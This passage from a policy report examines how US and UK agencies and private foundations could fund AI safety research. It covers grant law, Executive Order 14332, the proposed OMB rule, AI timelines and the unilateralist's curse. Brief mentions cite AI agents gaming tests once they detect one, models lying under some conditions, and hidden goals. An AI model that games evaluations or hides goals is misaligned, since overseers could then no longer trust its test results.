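UKRI has moved even further from the 1960s model. Its 2026 competition for explainable AI research uses distributed peer review, in which applicants judge one another's proposals. UKRI (2026) says the method has produced positive results for other funders, but Stafford's trial is a reason to be less enthusiastic.

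### X-Labs and what governments might fund next

NSF's X-Labs program is much larger than any of these, at $1.5 billion over ten years, but it isn't an AI safety program. Its teams have considerable autonomy between milestones. NSF funds them through "other transactions", federal agreements that are exempt from many of the rules for standard contracts and grants. According to Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, a team can get up to $1.5 million in a first phase and as much as $50 million a year in the next. Applicants write eight pages, and those NSF invites then defend the idea in person, where they can't rely on the written version.

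The idea goes back to Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, who proposed in 2025 that federal agencies give large, flexible, multi-year awards to independent research organizations. It follows from the think tank's older argument for funding organizations instead of projects. NSF's version adds milestones, which have the same advantages and drawbacks as DARPA's.

The topic with a July 2026 deadline, quantum systems, doesn't cover AI safety. An AI safety topic would suit the format well, since a lab of 40 to 80 people needs salaries and computing for several years, and a university project grant is a poor way to pay for them. It would also give an organization like Resolution a second possible funder. But at $50 million a year each, the $1.5 billion budget would support only three labs over a decade.

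The other public plans are more modest. AI Forge expects a new funding call about every six months, ARIA may run another Safeguarded AI call in 2027, and AISI's academic grants have not yet replaced the Alignment Project. These plans would extend existing programs without giving a single official a budget for long-running grants to a few AI safety groups. For now, a researcher who wants that kind of support has to ask a private donor.

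| Program | Who chooses the teams | Length of award | Trust in the program manager | Trust in the grantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | A governing council | 12 months | Little | Little: one set challenge, and approval for changes to the team |
| Safeguarded AI, software platform | The director, with the chief executive's approval | 27 to 30 months | Much | Some: a decision after one year on whether to continue |
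| Safeguarded AI, cybersecurity | The director, with the chief executive's approval | 10 to 15 months | Much | Little: ARIA approves a new target every eight weeks |
| Alignment Project | Expert reviewers and a moderation board | 4 to 6 months planned | Little | Some: researchers choose the subject but get little time |
| X-Labs | NSF, after a written proposal and an oral defense | Several years, in phases | Some | Much, between milestones |

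## Legal limits on discretionary government research grants

A US agency that wanted to fund a few AI safety groups the way Licklider funded MIT would have to use one of three kinds of legal instrument, each with its own rules on competition. One of these is the grant, and a 2025 presidential order has also given political appointees a say over individual grant awards.

### Contracts, grants and other transactions

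A procurement contract buys something for the government's own use. A grant supports work that benefits the public, and a cooperative agreement is a grant in which the agency's staff expect to take a substantial part in the work. Congress drew these distinctions in the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977. An "other transaction" is an agreement that is none of these, and an agency needs specific permission from Congress to sign one.

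| Instrument | Competition | Does the 2025 order apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | Open to all, with a short list of exceptions | No |
| Grant or cooperative agreement | Encouraged in general, and compulsory under many programs' own laws | Yes |
| Other transaction | Depends on the statute, but usually expected where practicable | Probably not |

Project MAC ran under a contract that the Navy's research office managed for ARPA. Since the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, an agency has generally had to open its contracts to everyone able to do the work. One exception covers an unsolicited proposal with a unique and innovative idea, but contracting rules have long required proposers to develop such ideas without government direction. MIT could hardly have used this exception, because ARPA's Licklider had helped to shape Fano's proposal. A grant wouldn't have avoided the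 competition requirement, since another statute forbids the Defense Department to give a university a research grant without competition.

Licklider's best option today would be a broad agency announcement, in which an agency describes its research interests in general terms and accepts proposals for months. The law treats this as full competition, even though the proposals may have little in common, as long as the agency chooses by scientific review. Government employees can do the review without an outside panel. Licklider could talk to MIT's researchers beforehand, evaluate their proposal with a few colleagues and choose it over the others. He would have to judge every proposal by the published criteria, record his reasons, and stop coaching Fano once the competition opened. At DARPA's usual pace, this would take six to eight months.

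Paying MIT three years ahead would be harder now than it was for ARPA. ARPA had money that didn't lapse, whereas the Defense Department now generally has two years to commit its research money. A manager can sign a five-year agreement, but most of the funding for the later years depends on future budgets.

Conflict-of-interest law applies to officials whichever funding instrument the agency uses. Federal employees commit a crime if they take part in a decision that affects their own finances, their spouse's, or those of an employer they are negotiating to join. Congress passed this law in October 1962, the month Licklider arrived at ARPA. Under ethics rules, officials should also stay out of matters involving a recent employer, normally for a year. Licklider chose to do roughly this with BBN. The rules on friendship are looser. Officials should step aside if a reasonable person would doubt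 their impartiality, but they largely make that judgment themselves, so Licklider could perhaps have handled Fano's proposal under today's rules.

An official who has run a contract worth more than $10 million can't take pay from the contractor for a year afterward. Congress extended this ban to the Defense Department's other transactions for prototypes, but the ban doesn't cover grants.

DARPA has some freedoms that ordinary agencies lack. Since the late 1990s it has been able to hire scientists and engineers for limited terms without the usual civil service process, and to pay them above the usual scale. In 1989 Congress let it sign flexible agreements called "other transactions," and later gave several other agencies the same power. These laws make it easier for DARPA to recruit a program manager like J.C.R. Licklider and to use such agreements, but they don't let that manager skip competition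 whenever he already knows whom he wants to fund.

### Executive Order 14332

President Trump signed an order on August 7, 2025, that changed who makes the final decision on grants. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025), covers grants, cooperative agreements and "similar" financial assistance, but not money that the law entitles recipients to, such as block grants and formula grants.

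The order requires each agency head to name a senior appointee, either a presidential appointee or another high-ranking political hire, to review new funding calls and individual awards. Appointees must use their own judgment and may not "ministerially ratify or routinely defer to the recommendations of others." When the order came out, federal grant staff worried about added bureaucracy and political interference, according to Government Executive (2025).

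This clause restricts program managers as much as panels. At ARPA-E, which makes most of its awards through cooperative agreements, the agency's head nearly always follows the program directors' recommendations. If a senior appointee did that under the order, it would look much like routine deference. Licklider also needed approval from his director, Ruina, but Ruina was an engineer who asked whether the science was good. The order doesn't require appointees to know the field. They have to ask whether an award fits the law, the agency's priorities and the national interest, and, where that applies, whether it will "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities".

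Agencies may keep using peer review, but only as advice. For a scientific grant, the order requires review by just one expert in the subject, who can be the program officer. By itself, this rule would help free program officers from panels, but combined with the rest of the order, it shifts power from the panel to the appointee.

The order also directs agencies to spread grants over a broad range of recipients "rather than to a select group of repeat players". IPTO's centers of excellence were such a group, as are the organizations that Coefficient Giving funds repeatedly. There is a reasonable case for this clause, and the departments that IPTO passed over would have agreed with it. Agencies are also supposed to weigh an institution's record of rigorous work above its prestige, and to fund both quick results and possible long-term breakthroughs. But a grants officer who took the clause on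 repeat players seriously would find it hard to give one alignment group a third large award because the first two had gone well.

Several other clauses limit how far agencies can trust grantees. Awards should include clear benchmarks for progress. Appointees must review awards every year, and the review must hold the officials who selected the awards accountable. An official who is judged every year has little reason to fund work that takes as long to produce results as the Hughes investigators' work did. Where practicable, grantees must also explain each withdrawal of money in writing, and they need the agency's approval to spend general funds on specific projects.

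Finally, the order tells agencies to allow termination for convenience in all discretionary grants, which means they can end an award without showing that the recipient failed. DARPA managers also stop projects early, but usually because the work has missed a technical target. Under the order, an agency could end a grant that was going as planned because it no longer advanced the agency's priorities, for example after a new appointee changed them.

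Funding for some AI safety research is fairly secure for now. AI Forge's research areas come from the White House's AI Action Plan, so a proposal in one of them can credibly claim to advance the president's policy. A project on racial bias in AI models would have a much weaker claim. But a researcher planning a five-year program has to guess what the priorities will be in its later years.

### The argument over political review

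The order's opening section gives supporters' main reasons. Taxpayers have paid for projects that many find objectionable. Outside researchers can't reproduce a significant share of federally funded results, and much of the money goes to university overhead. Complicated applications favor institutions that can afford lawyers and technical experts, so the best proposals don't always win. More generally, elected officials, unlike reviewers, answer to voters for how the government spends money.

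Critics agree with parts of this, and scientific societies have complained about paperwork for years. But in August 2025 a group of these societies asked Congress to keep independent peer review as the "cornerstone" of scientific grantmaking and warned that termination for convenience would discourage potentially controversial research, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Aug 29 2025* (2025).

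The argument from democracy supports letting a president decide how much to spend on AI safety compared with cancer, and perhaps which kinds of AI safety matter most, but it is a weaker reason to let an appointee choose between two interpretability proposals. Critics of political review overstate their case when they call panel decisions "merit", since panels can barely rank strong proposals. But the case for letting one person overrule a panel depends on that person knowing the researchers and the field. Goldstein and Kearney's evidence from ARPA-E concerns technical experts who had designed the programs, so it gives little support to political review.

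### The proposed grants rule

An executive order binds officials, but the next president can revoke it in a day, which is harder to do with a regulation. On May 29, 2026, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending, proposed turning much of the order into regulation. OMB said in *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) that its aims were transparency, accountability and oversight. The Defense Department, the Energy Department and NSF were among the agencies that joined the proposal.

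Federal grants must comply first with the program's statute, then with regulations, and then with the agency's guidance and the terms of the award. Agencies have adopted the government-wide grant rules, known as the Uniform Guidance, in regulation, but the text describes itself as guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) explains that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wants the rules to be binding in their own right. Once OMB had changed them through a public rulemaking, later changes would apply automatically to every participating agency.

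The proposed rule runs to 412 pages. The law firm Covington went through it in Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework* (2026). Several changes would affect anyone trying to fund research on trust:

- Agencies could end an award that no longer served their priorities or the national interest "as they exist at the time of the termination", and they wouldn't have to offer a hearing.
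- Agencies could also suspend work on an award.
- Agencies could make fixed-amount awards only where a statute allowed it. These awards, currently capped at $500,000, pay an agreed sum without detailed rules on how the recipient spends it, so they are the closest thing in the grant rules to a trust-based grant.
- Agencies would have to post public notices for all discretionary awards, including those they don't open to competition.
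- Applicants would have to disclose whether anyone working on the proposal or the project had been employed by the funding agency in the previous two years.
- Grantees couldn't spend the money on collaborations with "covered" foreign countries, including foreign adversaries.

The disclosure rule would help AI safety funding by revealing when people move between funder and grantee, which made IPTO look closed to outsiders, and it would do so with almost no added burden. The ban on foreign collaboration would hinder safety research by ruling out joint work with Chinese universities on a federal grant, even though an accident with a powerful AI system could harm people in both the United States and China.

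Opponents of the proposed OMB grants rule objected mostly on legal grounds. The Association of American Universities (AAU, 2026) argued that OMB was exceeding its authority and relying on executive orders already under challenge in court. *OMB Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance Comment Letter* (2026), posted by the California Attorney General's office, raised the separation of powers, arguing that Congress creates grant programs and agencies can't add sweeping conditions that it never authorized. Vergano (2026) reported in Scientific American's *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say* that the rule would make grant review opaque. OMB conceded that it couldn't quantify the costs, according to the American Institute of Biological Sciences' *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026).

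*Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that OMB received almost half a million responses, while the science news site Eos put the number of comments above 340,000. OMB had reviewed almost 165,000 of them by early September, according to Zhang's *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill* (2026).

### The freeze and what followed

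OMB had planned for the rule to take effect on October 1, but Section 157 of a short-term spending law bars it from issuing this rule or a "substantially similar" one through December 11, 2026. The law passed the Senate by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and Trump signed it on September 2. In June, House Republicans had twice voted down amendments to block the proposal, so the large House majority probably reflects a wish to avoid a shutdown before the midterm elections more than a change of mind about grants.

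Despite the freeze, agencies can still terminate grants under the terms those grants already contain, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). The executive order also remains in force. Stuart Shapiro of Rutgers University told Zhang that OMB's staff could probably keep working on the rule's final text. OMB's director, Russell Vought, has said the office won't implement the rule until January 1.

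NSF had meanwhile drafted its own version of several of OMB's changes. Van Deelen (2026) reported in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* that NSF dropped them after more than 3,000 comments and will wait for OMB's final rule before trying again. NSF also deleted "changes in priorities" from its list of reasons for ending a grant. FASEB (2026), a federation of 21 biological and medical societies, welcomed the deletion but noted that it changes less than it appears to. NSF's guide still refers to the Uniform Guidance, whose current text already lets agencies end awards that no longer serve their priorities if the award's terms allow it. The guide doesn't specify which version of that text applies, so a new OMB rule could reach NSF's grants without a separate NSF decision. According to AIBS, other agencies are still writing pieces of the proposal into their own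 policies.

By early December, none of the pending spending bills would extend the block, according to the campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*. Political Wire's *Shutdown Deal Could Hinge On Trump* (2026) relayed a report on December 3 that the two parties were making progress on a deal, with war funding and munitions as the main bargaining points. Cohen (2026) wrote in *BGOV Budget* that negotiators still hadn't reached a deal by December 7. If Congress funds the government without renewing Section 157, OMB can finish the rule.

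### Terminated grants in court

The Trump administration has ended or paused billions of dollars in grants, according to CRS, often because it thought they didn't match its policies. Researchers and universities sued. In August 2025, a federal judge in California ordered NSF to restore suspended grants at UCLA, but shortly afterward the Supreme Court let NIH's cuts go ahead. AIP's *FYI This Week* reported both rulings.

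In the NIH case, the Supreme Court decided, five to four, that a demand for money under a terminated grant probably belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. That court can award damages but generally can't order an agency to restart a grant. The justices left in place a lower court's ruling against the internal guidance behind the cuts. So a grantee may be able to show that the agency's policy was unlawful and still not get its funding back in time.

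In the UCLA case, the researchers themselves sued. Because the university signs the grant, an individual researcher has no contract to enforce in the Court of Federal Claims and so has a better argument for staying in federal district court. An independent AI safety nonprofit that signs its own grant would, like a university, have a weaker argument for staying there.

Researchers can't rely on a five-year grant if an agency can end it in the second year for reasons unrelated to their work. A laboratory that wins damages two years after losing its grant may have no staff left to pay.

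### Whether other transactions fall outside the order

NSF's use of other transactions for its X-Labs could offer a way around these limits. In its solicitation, NSF describes the agreement as "neither a FAR-based procurement contract nor a financial assistance instrument" (the FAR is the regulation on federal purchasing). The year before, NSF's Rebecca Chmiel said the awards would be exempt from the Uniform Guidance, according to *NSF to Issue Large, ‘Flexible’ Grants to Nontraditional Teams* (Zhang, 2025).

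If NSF's description is right, the order doesn't apply, because it covers only grants, cooperative agreements and similar financial assistance. The best counterargument is that an agreement's name shouldn't determine whether the order applies. An X-Lab award pays an outside team to do research for the public's benefit, as a grant does, and a White House lawyer could call it a "similar award of financial assistance". The order also exempts certain Commerce Department agreements, including CHIPS Act awards, from termination for convenience. It doesn't exempt NSF's other transactions, although NSF's authority to sign them comes from the same 2022 law.

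The text favors NSF, but this may offer little protection in practice. NSF's director works for the president, and nothing stops the White House from asking for the same political review of other transactions. How secure a team's funding is depends mostly on the termination terms it negotiates.

Other transactions don't restore Licklider's freedom to choose, either. The law requires NSF's technology directorate to make its research awards "on a competitive basis", according to CounselStack's copy of the text. For X-Labs, outside and government experts review the oral proposals, an NSF team ranks them, and an agreements officer selects among them, aiming for a balanced set of teams. Applicants must disclose financial interests that could conflict with the work and explain how they will manage them.

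NSF requires an X-Lab to be independent of any parent institution. The lab's leaders must control its hiring, spending and research direction, and be able to make decisions in days. A university couldn't delay the lab's hiring, but the lab would still need NSF's approval to replace a senior researcher. It would also receive most of its money only after reaching measurable milestones. Legally, an AI safety X-Lab could have much more freedom than a grantee, though less than MIT had under Project MAC.

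### ARIA's founding Act

Britain went further by writing a law for one agency. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 lets ARIA give particular weight to research with large potential benefits and "a high risk of failure". An auditor can still ask whether ARIA spent its money properly, but a failed project isn't by itself evidence that a director broke the rules. Ministers can give ARIA directions on national security but have no general power to choose or veto its projects, whereas Executive Order 14332 requires political appointees to review US federal discretionary grants.

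Parliament also exempted ARIA from the procurement rules that bind other public bodies, so a program director can buy equipment or research services without running a standard tender. Procurement law never governed ordinary research grants, so the exemption mainly affects purchases. ARIA still chose to run competitions with outside reviewers.

The most disputed provision exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request official records. Ministers argued that answering requests would burden a small agency. Critics replied that DARPA answers them under American law and seems to manage. People can still ask ARIA's parent department for what it holds, and ARIA publishes a list of the projects it funds. But no one has a right to see ARIA's records of why a Safeguarded AI director turned down a particular team. An agency with so few outside checks on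 its choices could have handled more disclosure.

ARIA also has some protection against a change of government. Ministers can't dissolve it until February 2032, ten years after the Act became law. They can cut its budget sooner, though, so the Act protects the institution better than its grantees.

### Tax rules for private foundations

American private foundations don't have to hold competitions, publish calls for proposals or consult reviewers. Their main limits come from the tax code, which penalizes certain uses of money. A foundation must generally pay out about 5 percent of its investment assets each year. It can't make deals that benefit its major donors, its managers or their families, apart from reasonable pay for necessary work. If a donor owns shares in an AI company, research that helps every AI company would probably count as only an incidental benefit to that donor. The ban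 doesn't cover grants to a staff member's friends or former colleagues, so foundations need their own policies on those.

Under the tax code, a foundation can give a university or another public charity unrestricted money with very little paperwork. If it funds a start-up or another body that isn't a public charity, it normally has to investigate the recipient beforehand, sign a written agreement, collect reports and tell the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) about the grant. A foundation that skips these steps owes a tax of 20 percent of the grant, which rises to 100 percent if it doesn't correct the mistake. It faces the same penalties for a grant earmarked for lobbying, which is a real risk in AI safety because a group may do technical research and also campaign for a bill.

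A foundation that makes grants to individuals for study or research must use an objective and nondiscriminatory selection procedure that the IRS has approved in advance. It can still choose someone it knows, because Treasury regulations don't require it to select from a group if it picks a person for being exceptionally qualified for the purpose of the grant. Donor-advised funds, which are accounts that donors hold at a charity, can't make grants to individuals.

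Some wealthy donors avoid most of these rules by giving through an ordinary company and forgoing the tax deduction. They would hardly need to do this to make a large award to a university. A private foundation could legally have funded Project MAC in 1963 just as Licklider did. It still could today, without a competition and with the donor's staff helping to write the proposal.

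## Whether AI safety research today resembles computing research in 1962

A private donor could legally repeat Project MAC today, but Licklider's method also suited the computing research of his day. Only a few people led the field, few other funders shared his goals, nobody faced a deadline, and it was clear whether a system worked. AI safety research in late 2026 meets some of these conditions much better than others.

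### A small field with better offers

Licklider could keep track of most of his field himself. His first list had nine funding recipients, and he had already worked with several of the leaders.

AI safety is a bigger field than computing research was in 1962, but it is still small. According to one 2025 estimate, about 600 people were doing technical work full time, twice as many as in 2022, and another 500 worked in policy and other non-technical jobs. A grantmaker can't know 600 researchers well, but far fewer of them could lead a new organization, and a diligent grantmaker could know most of those. This favors having a program manager who picks people to fund.

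The people worth picking now have much better offers. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what new AI models can do, advertises salaries of up to $503,000 and still can't hire enough researchers, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money to grow to many times its 35 staff but couldn't find the people. AI companies are also hiring away professors and students, and Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. Some researchers do leave the companies. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains moving to METR by arguing that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety.

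When people are scarcer than money, a large grant partly moves researchers from one safety job to another. If a new group hires 20 people and 15 of them come from other safety groups, the field gains five. IPTO's centers dealt with the shortage by training students. Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and it admits that this could reduce opportunities for them. A funder who wanted to grow the field as IPTO did would have to pay someone else to train people.

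### Companies with more money

ARPA dominated academic computing but not computing as a whole. IBM spent roughly $5 billion in the 1960s on its System/360 computers, while IPTO, ARPA's computing office, had a budget of $15 million in 1965. ARPA could still lead in time-sharing because IBM was slow to take it seriously. In 1964 Project MAC chose a General Electric computer for its next system, since IBM's new machines lacked hardware that the researchers wanted.

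AI companies take more interest in safety than IBM took in time-sharing. They do most of the safety research on the largest models, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*. They also have far more computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling about every nine months. A one-gigawatt data center costs tens of billions of dollars, so the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year would pay for a few percent of one.

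How a company uses its own computers could therefore matter more than any outside grant. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. In one case, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if the company goes at full speed. Moving computing from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers it to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions about how much safety research helps, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts.

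Outside funders can still look for good work that the AI industry neglects, as the computer industry once neglected time-sharing. Resolution thinks safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental. It also wants to be free to raise the alarm if it finds only obstacles.

Independent safety groups usually need access to AI companies' models, whereas ARPA could simply buy IPTO's grantees a computer. Resolution expects that some of the best models will go long periods without being widely available, and that companies may refuse to share them with groups whose security is weak. Money helps, because a large organization can afford better security. Through AI Forge, DARPA promises university teams access to leading models and large-scale computing.

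### How much time is left

In 1963, Licklider wrote to his grantees about a computer network. The ARPANET connected its first sites in 1969, and most people didn't hear of the internet until the 1990s. Some forecasters now think AI safety researchers have a year or two to do their work.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast dates sharply earlier. METR estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it wouldn't be surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of reaching that level by November at less than 4 percent.

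They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. At that point a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers in the world working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) has second thoughts about METR's findings after largely endorsing them. Anthropic has probably given its researchers much more computing for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli also questions informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said AI made their work up to 12 times faster. He calculates that with even a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic would do better to fire 98 percent of its researchers than to give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own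 researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40 percent of headcount, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. AI that is superb at AI research may still be slow to master fields where collecting data takes a long time.

Other doubters, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, reject the whole picture. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative without being anything like a separate, superintelligent species. It appeared before most of the evidence that moved the forecasters. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that the usual claims combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. A funder can accept the first and doubt the second, which matters more for the length of a grant.

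The forecasters' own record suggests caution about exact dates. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent of the pace their scenario predicted, and they later raised this to about 75 percent. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November update gives an earlier date for a harder milestone. A five-year grant based on any one of these forecasts could look badly timed within six months.

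### What a long grant means if the deadline may be short

A short deadline hurts slow research, but slow research can still be worth more than quick studies. Suppose a quick study produces one unit of useful results a year, while a theory program produces ten units, all at the end of its fourth year. Suppose too that the chance of results arriving in time to matter is 90 percent after one year, 60 after two, 40 after three and 25 after four. Four quick studies are then worth 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.25 = 2.15 units on average, and the theory program is worth 10 × 0.25 = 2.5.

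The theory program would be worth two and a half times as much as the studies if there were plenty of time, but with this deadline the two are nearly even. A funder who expected the program to produce eight units instead of ten should choose the studies. The choice therefore depends heavily on how good the slow research would be, which nobody can measure in advance either.

If AI is doing most AI research by 2028, it may also be able to finish a four-year theory program in much less time, and a group that started in 2026 would at least know which questions to give it. Resolution is making roughly this bet, though it isn't confident that automation will work in time.

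*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) calls for far more effort on work that pays off within six to twelve months. Outside technical groups would measure AI progress and investigate incidents, to give governments and companies the evidence and tools for a pause. Quick, renewable grants would suit this work well. Jurkovic still wants some people to work on alignment in case very capable AI arrives soon anyway.

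A grant can also last several years without committing anyone to slow research. A mathematician deciding whether to leave a tenured post cares about having three years of salary, whatever the project's schedule. If the grant is flexible, the group can spend three years of funding in one year when the deadline looks close, or move money from salaries to computing when the models improve. A fixed annual budget would prevent both. Short deadlines therefore make it more important to trust grantees to change plans, but they weaken the case for patient funding, which was most of what the Hughes investigators got.

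### From students and a shared computer to automated research

Project MAC paid for time on a large computer and for the people who used it, many of them students. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automated research, which requires paying for a great many tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models read and write. It is preparing to raise more than $1 billion, at least ten times its initial target, if it can show many automated investigations succeeding in parallel.

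Resolution plans to check the results with both proofs and experiments, so that false progress has to pass both. People will still choose which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. Models can prove hard theorems, but the group says they don't yet have the judgment of the best human researchers, who gained it through long experience and close mentoring.

One researcher with good judgment can now direct work that would once have needed a large laboratory, so it is more valuable for a program manager to pick the right person than it was in 1963. Picking the wrong person also does more harm, because a mistaken idea can use up a big computing budget in weeks and produce hundreds of plausible results.

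Funders can pay for computing in stages more easily than they can pay for people, because cutting off a token budget doesn't interrupt anyone's doctorate. They therefore have less need to promise money years ahead, as ARPA did for MIT. But buying tokens doesn't train graduates who can spread the new tools, as IPTO's students did.

### Results that anyone can check

When a time-sharing system failed, everyone logged in to it knew within seconds. Licklider could hand out money with little paperwork partly because he could visit a laboratory and try its system himself. IPTO's artificial intelligence work was much harder to judge, and it was the part of the program that got into trouble with Heilmeier.

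Some AI safety results are as easy to check as a time-sharing system was, but nobody can check others until it is too late to help.

| Claim | What would show that it's wrong | When |
|---|---|---|
| This theorem is true | A proof checker rejects the proof | Within minutes or hours |
| This safeguard stops today's attackers | A red team gets past it | Within days or months |
| This model lies under certain conditions | Other researchers can't reproduce the behavior | Within weeks |
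| This safeguard will also hold for stronger models | A stronger model defeats it | After somebody has built the model |
| This model has no hidden goals | The model acts on one | Possibly after its release, possibly never |

A failed safety test is much more informative than a passed one, because a red team that can't break a safeguard may not have been good enough. DARPA's guide to AI Forge says that results from today's benchmarks don't credibly predict how AI agents will perform in real use, and that capable agents can game a test once they learn they are in one. Schmidt Sciences adds that many tests are brittle and easy to train a model to pass, and that fixes that work on one family of models don't reliably carry over to another. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that even measuring what models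 can do is getting harder.

Proofs have a similar gap because their assumptions may not match reality, as with Safeguarded AI's gatekeeper. Resolution says mathematicians have proved safety guarantees for some simple learning algorithms, but not for neural networks, which underlie today's models. It plans to test whether the conclusions of its own simplified theorems hold in practice.

Researchers who know AI safety well can disagree about a whole line of work even after years of results. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a series of brief LessWrong posts, Braun (2026) complained that jobs and funding favor unambitious research and praised people who had taken risks and failed. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that the effort to work out how models compute their answers had probably been bad for the field overall, because the people doing it could have done more useful work. He was glad,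 though, that the Alignment Research Center, another very ambitious group, had tried its own approach. Neither man could settle the disagreement by showing that a machine worked or didn't.

Weak feedback is a problem for a funder who trusts both the manager and the grantee. A manager can leave a group alone for three years without much risk if the results will be clear at the end. If they won't be, a bad grant may be renewed several times. A hands-off funder could start with proof-based work and attempts to break safeguards, which come closest to the conditions Licklider had, but the most important claims are among the hardest to check.

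### Mistakes that do more than waste money

A failed IPTO project lost the government some money, but a safety project can fail in worse ways, such as by making AI more capable. Geoffrey Irving, now the head of Resolution, played an important early role in developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it. The technique became the main way to align models, but it also helped turn raw language models into chatbots that people would pay for. Researchers still disagree about whether it helped or harmed safety overall. Tools for automating safety research raise the same question, since much of the software would automate other AI research just as well.

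This matters to a funder because, in Gan's model, committing computing to safety before anyone knows which methods will work can have a large downside if safety work also advances capabilities. In most of the cases tested, the downside is small.

Safety research can also give false assurance. Suppose a company releases a risky model it would otherwise have held back, because a well-known group's test found nothing wrong. If the test was bad, the world is worse off than if the grant had produced nothing. Neither danger means that a committee should choose the projects, since committees can also miss these dangers. But managers usually defend their failures by arguing that one big success makes up for many of them, and that assumes a failure wastes only the grant money.

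### The unilateralist's curse

Several funders acting separately are more likely to back a harmful project than one funder alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) explains that when any member of a group can act without the others, the decision falls to the most optimistic member. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the 1850s, and it took only one landowner, who thought a few would do little harm, to do it.

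Suppose each funder has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a harmful project to be good. If *n* funders judge independently, the chance that all of them get it right is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that at least one pays for the project is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. For five funders, that is 41 percent. If each of Anthropic's seven founders then set up a foundation, the chance for all twelve funders would be 72 percent. This is true even if no funder is selfish or careless and the funders aren't biased toward optimism on average.

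The unilateralist's curse is worst for projects that are only somewhat harmful. In the paper's model, each person's estimate of a project's value is off by a random amount, typically about one unit. If the true value is −1, there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one of four people will mistakenly go ahead. If the project is twice as harmful, the chance is only about 9 percent. So the greater danger for AI safety comes from proposals on which sensible people disagree, such as a better way to make models follow long instructions, than from plainly reckless ones.

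The standard reply is that funders can talk to each other. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that funders first share what they know and, if they still disagree, hold a vote among everyone able to act and follow the majority. With five independent funders, a majority would approve a harmful project about 1 percent of the time.

But a majority will also block unusual good projects. The table compares the harmful project with a good one that each funder has only a 30 percent chance of appreciating.

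| Number of funders | Harmful project: any one can fund it | Harmful project: a majority must agree | Good but unusual project: any one can fund it | Good but unusual project: a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% | 66% | 22% |
| 5 | 41% | 1% | 83% | 16% |

The top row shows a program manager with sole authority. The paper notes that giving the decision to one person removes the curse, and illustrates this with a rule that the tallest member of the group decides. But such a rule does not protect against that person's own errors, and it also turns away most of the unusual good projects.

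The figures also depend on funders making their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same advisers, they will tend to be wrong together. In the extreme case, the chance that any of them backs the harmful project stays at 10 percent, but whenever one does, all five do, so a vote doesn't help.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that their advice does badly when applied to history, since it seems to imply that Galileo should have deferred to the Church. They suggest that people may remember the lone dissenters who turned out right and forget the others, and that past scholars may have been much too deferential for other reasons. If funders today are also too cautious, removing the curse could make things worse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the concession about history the center of its case against them.

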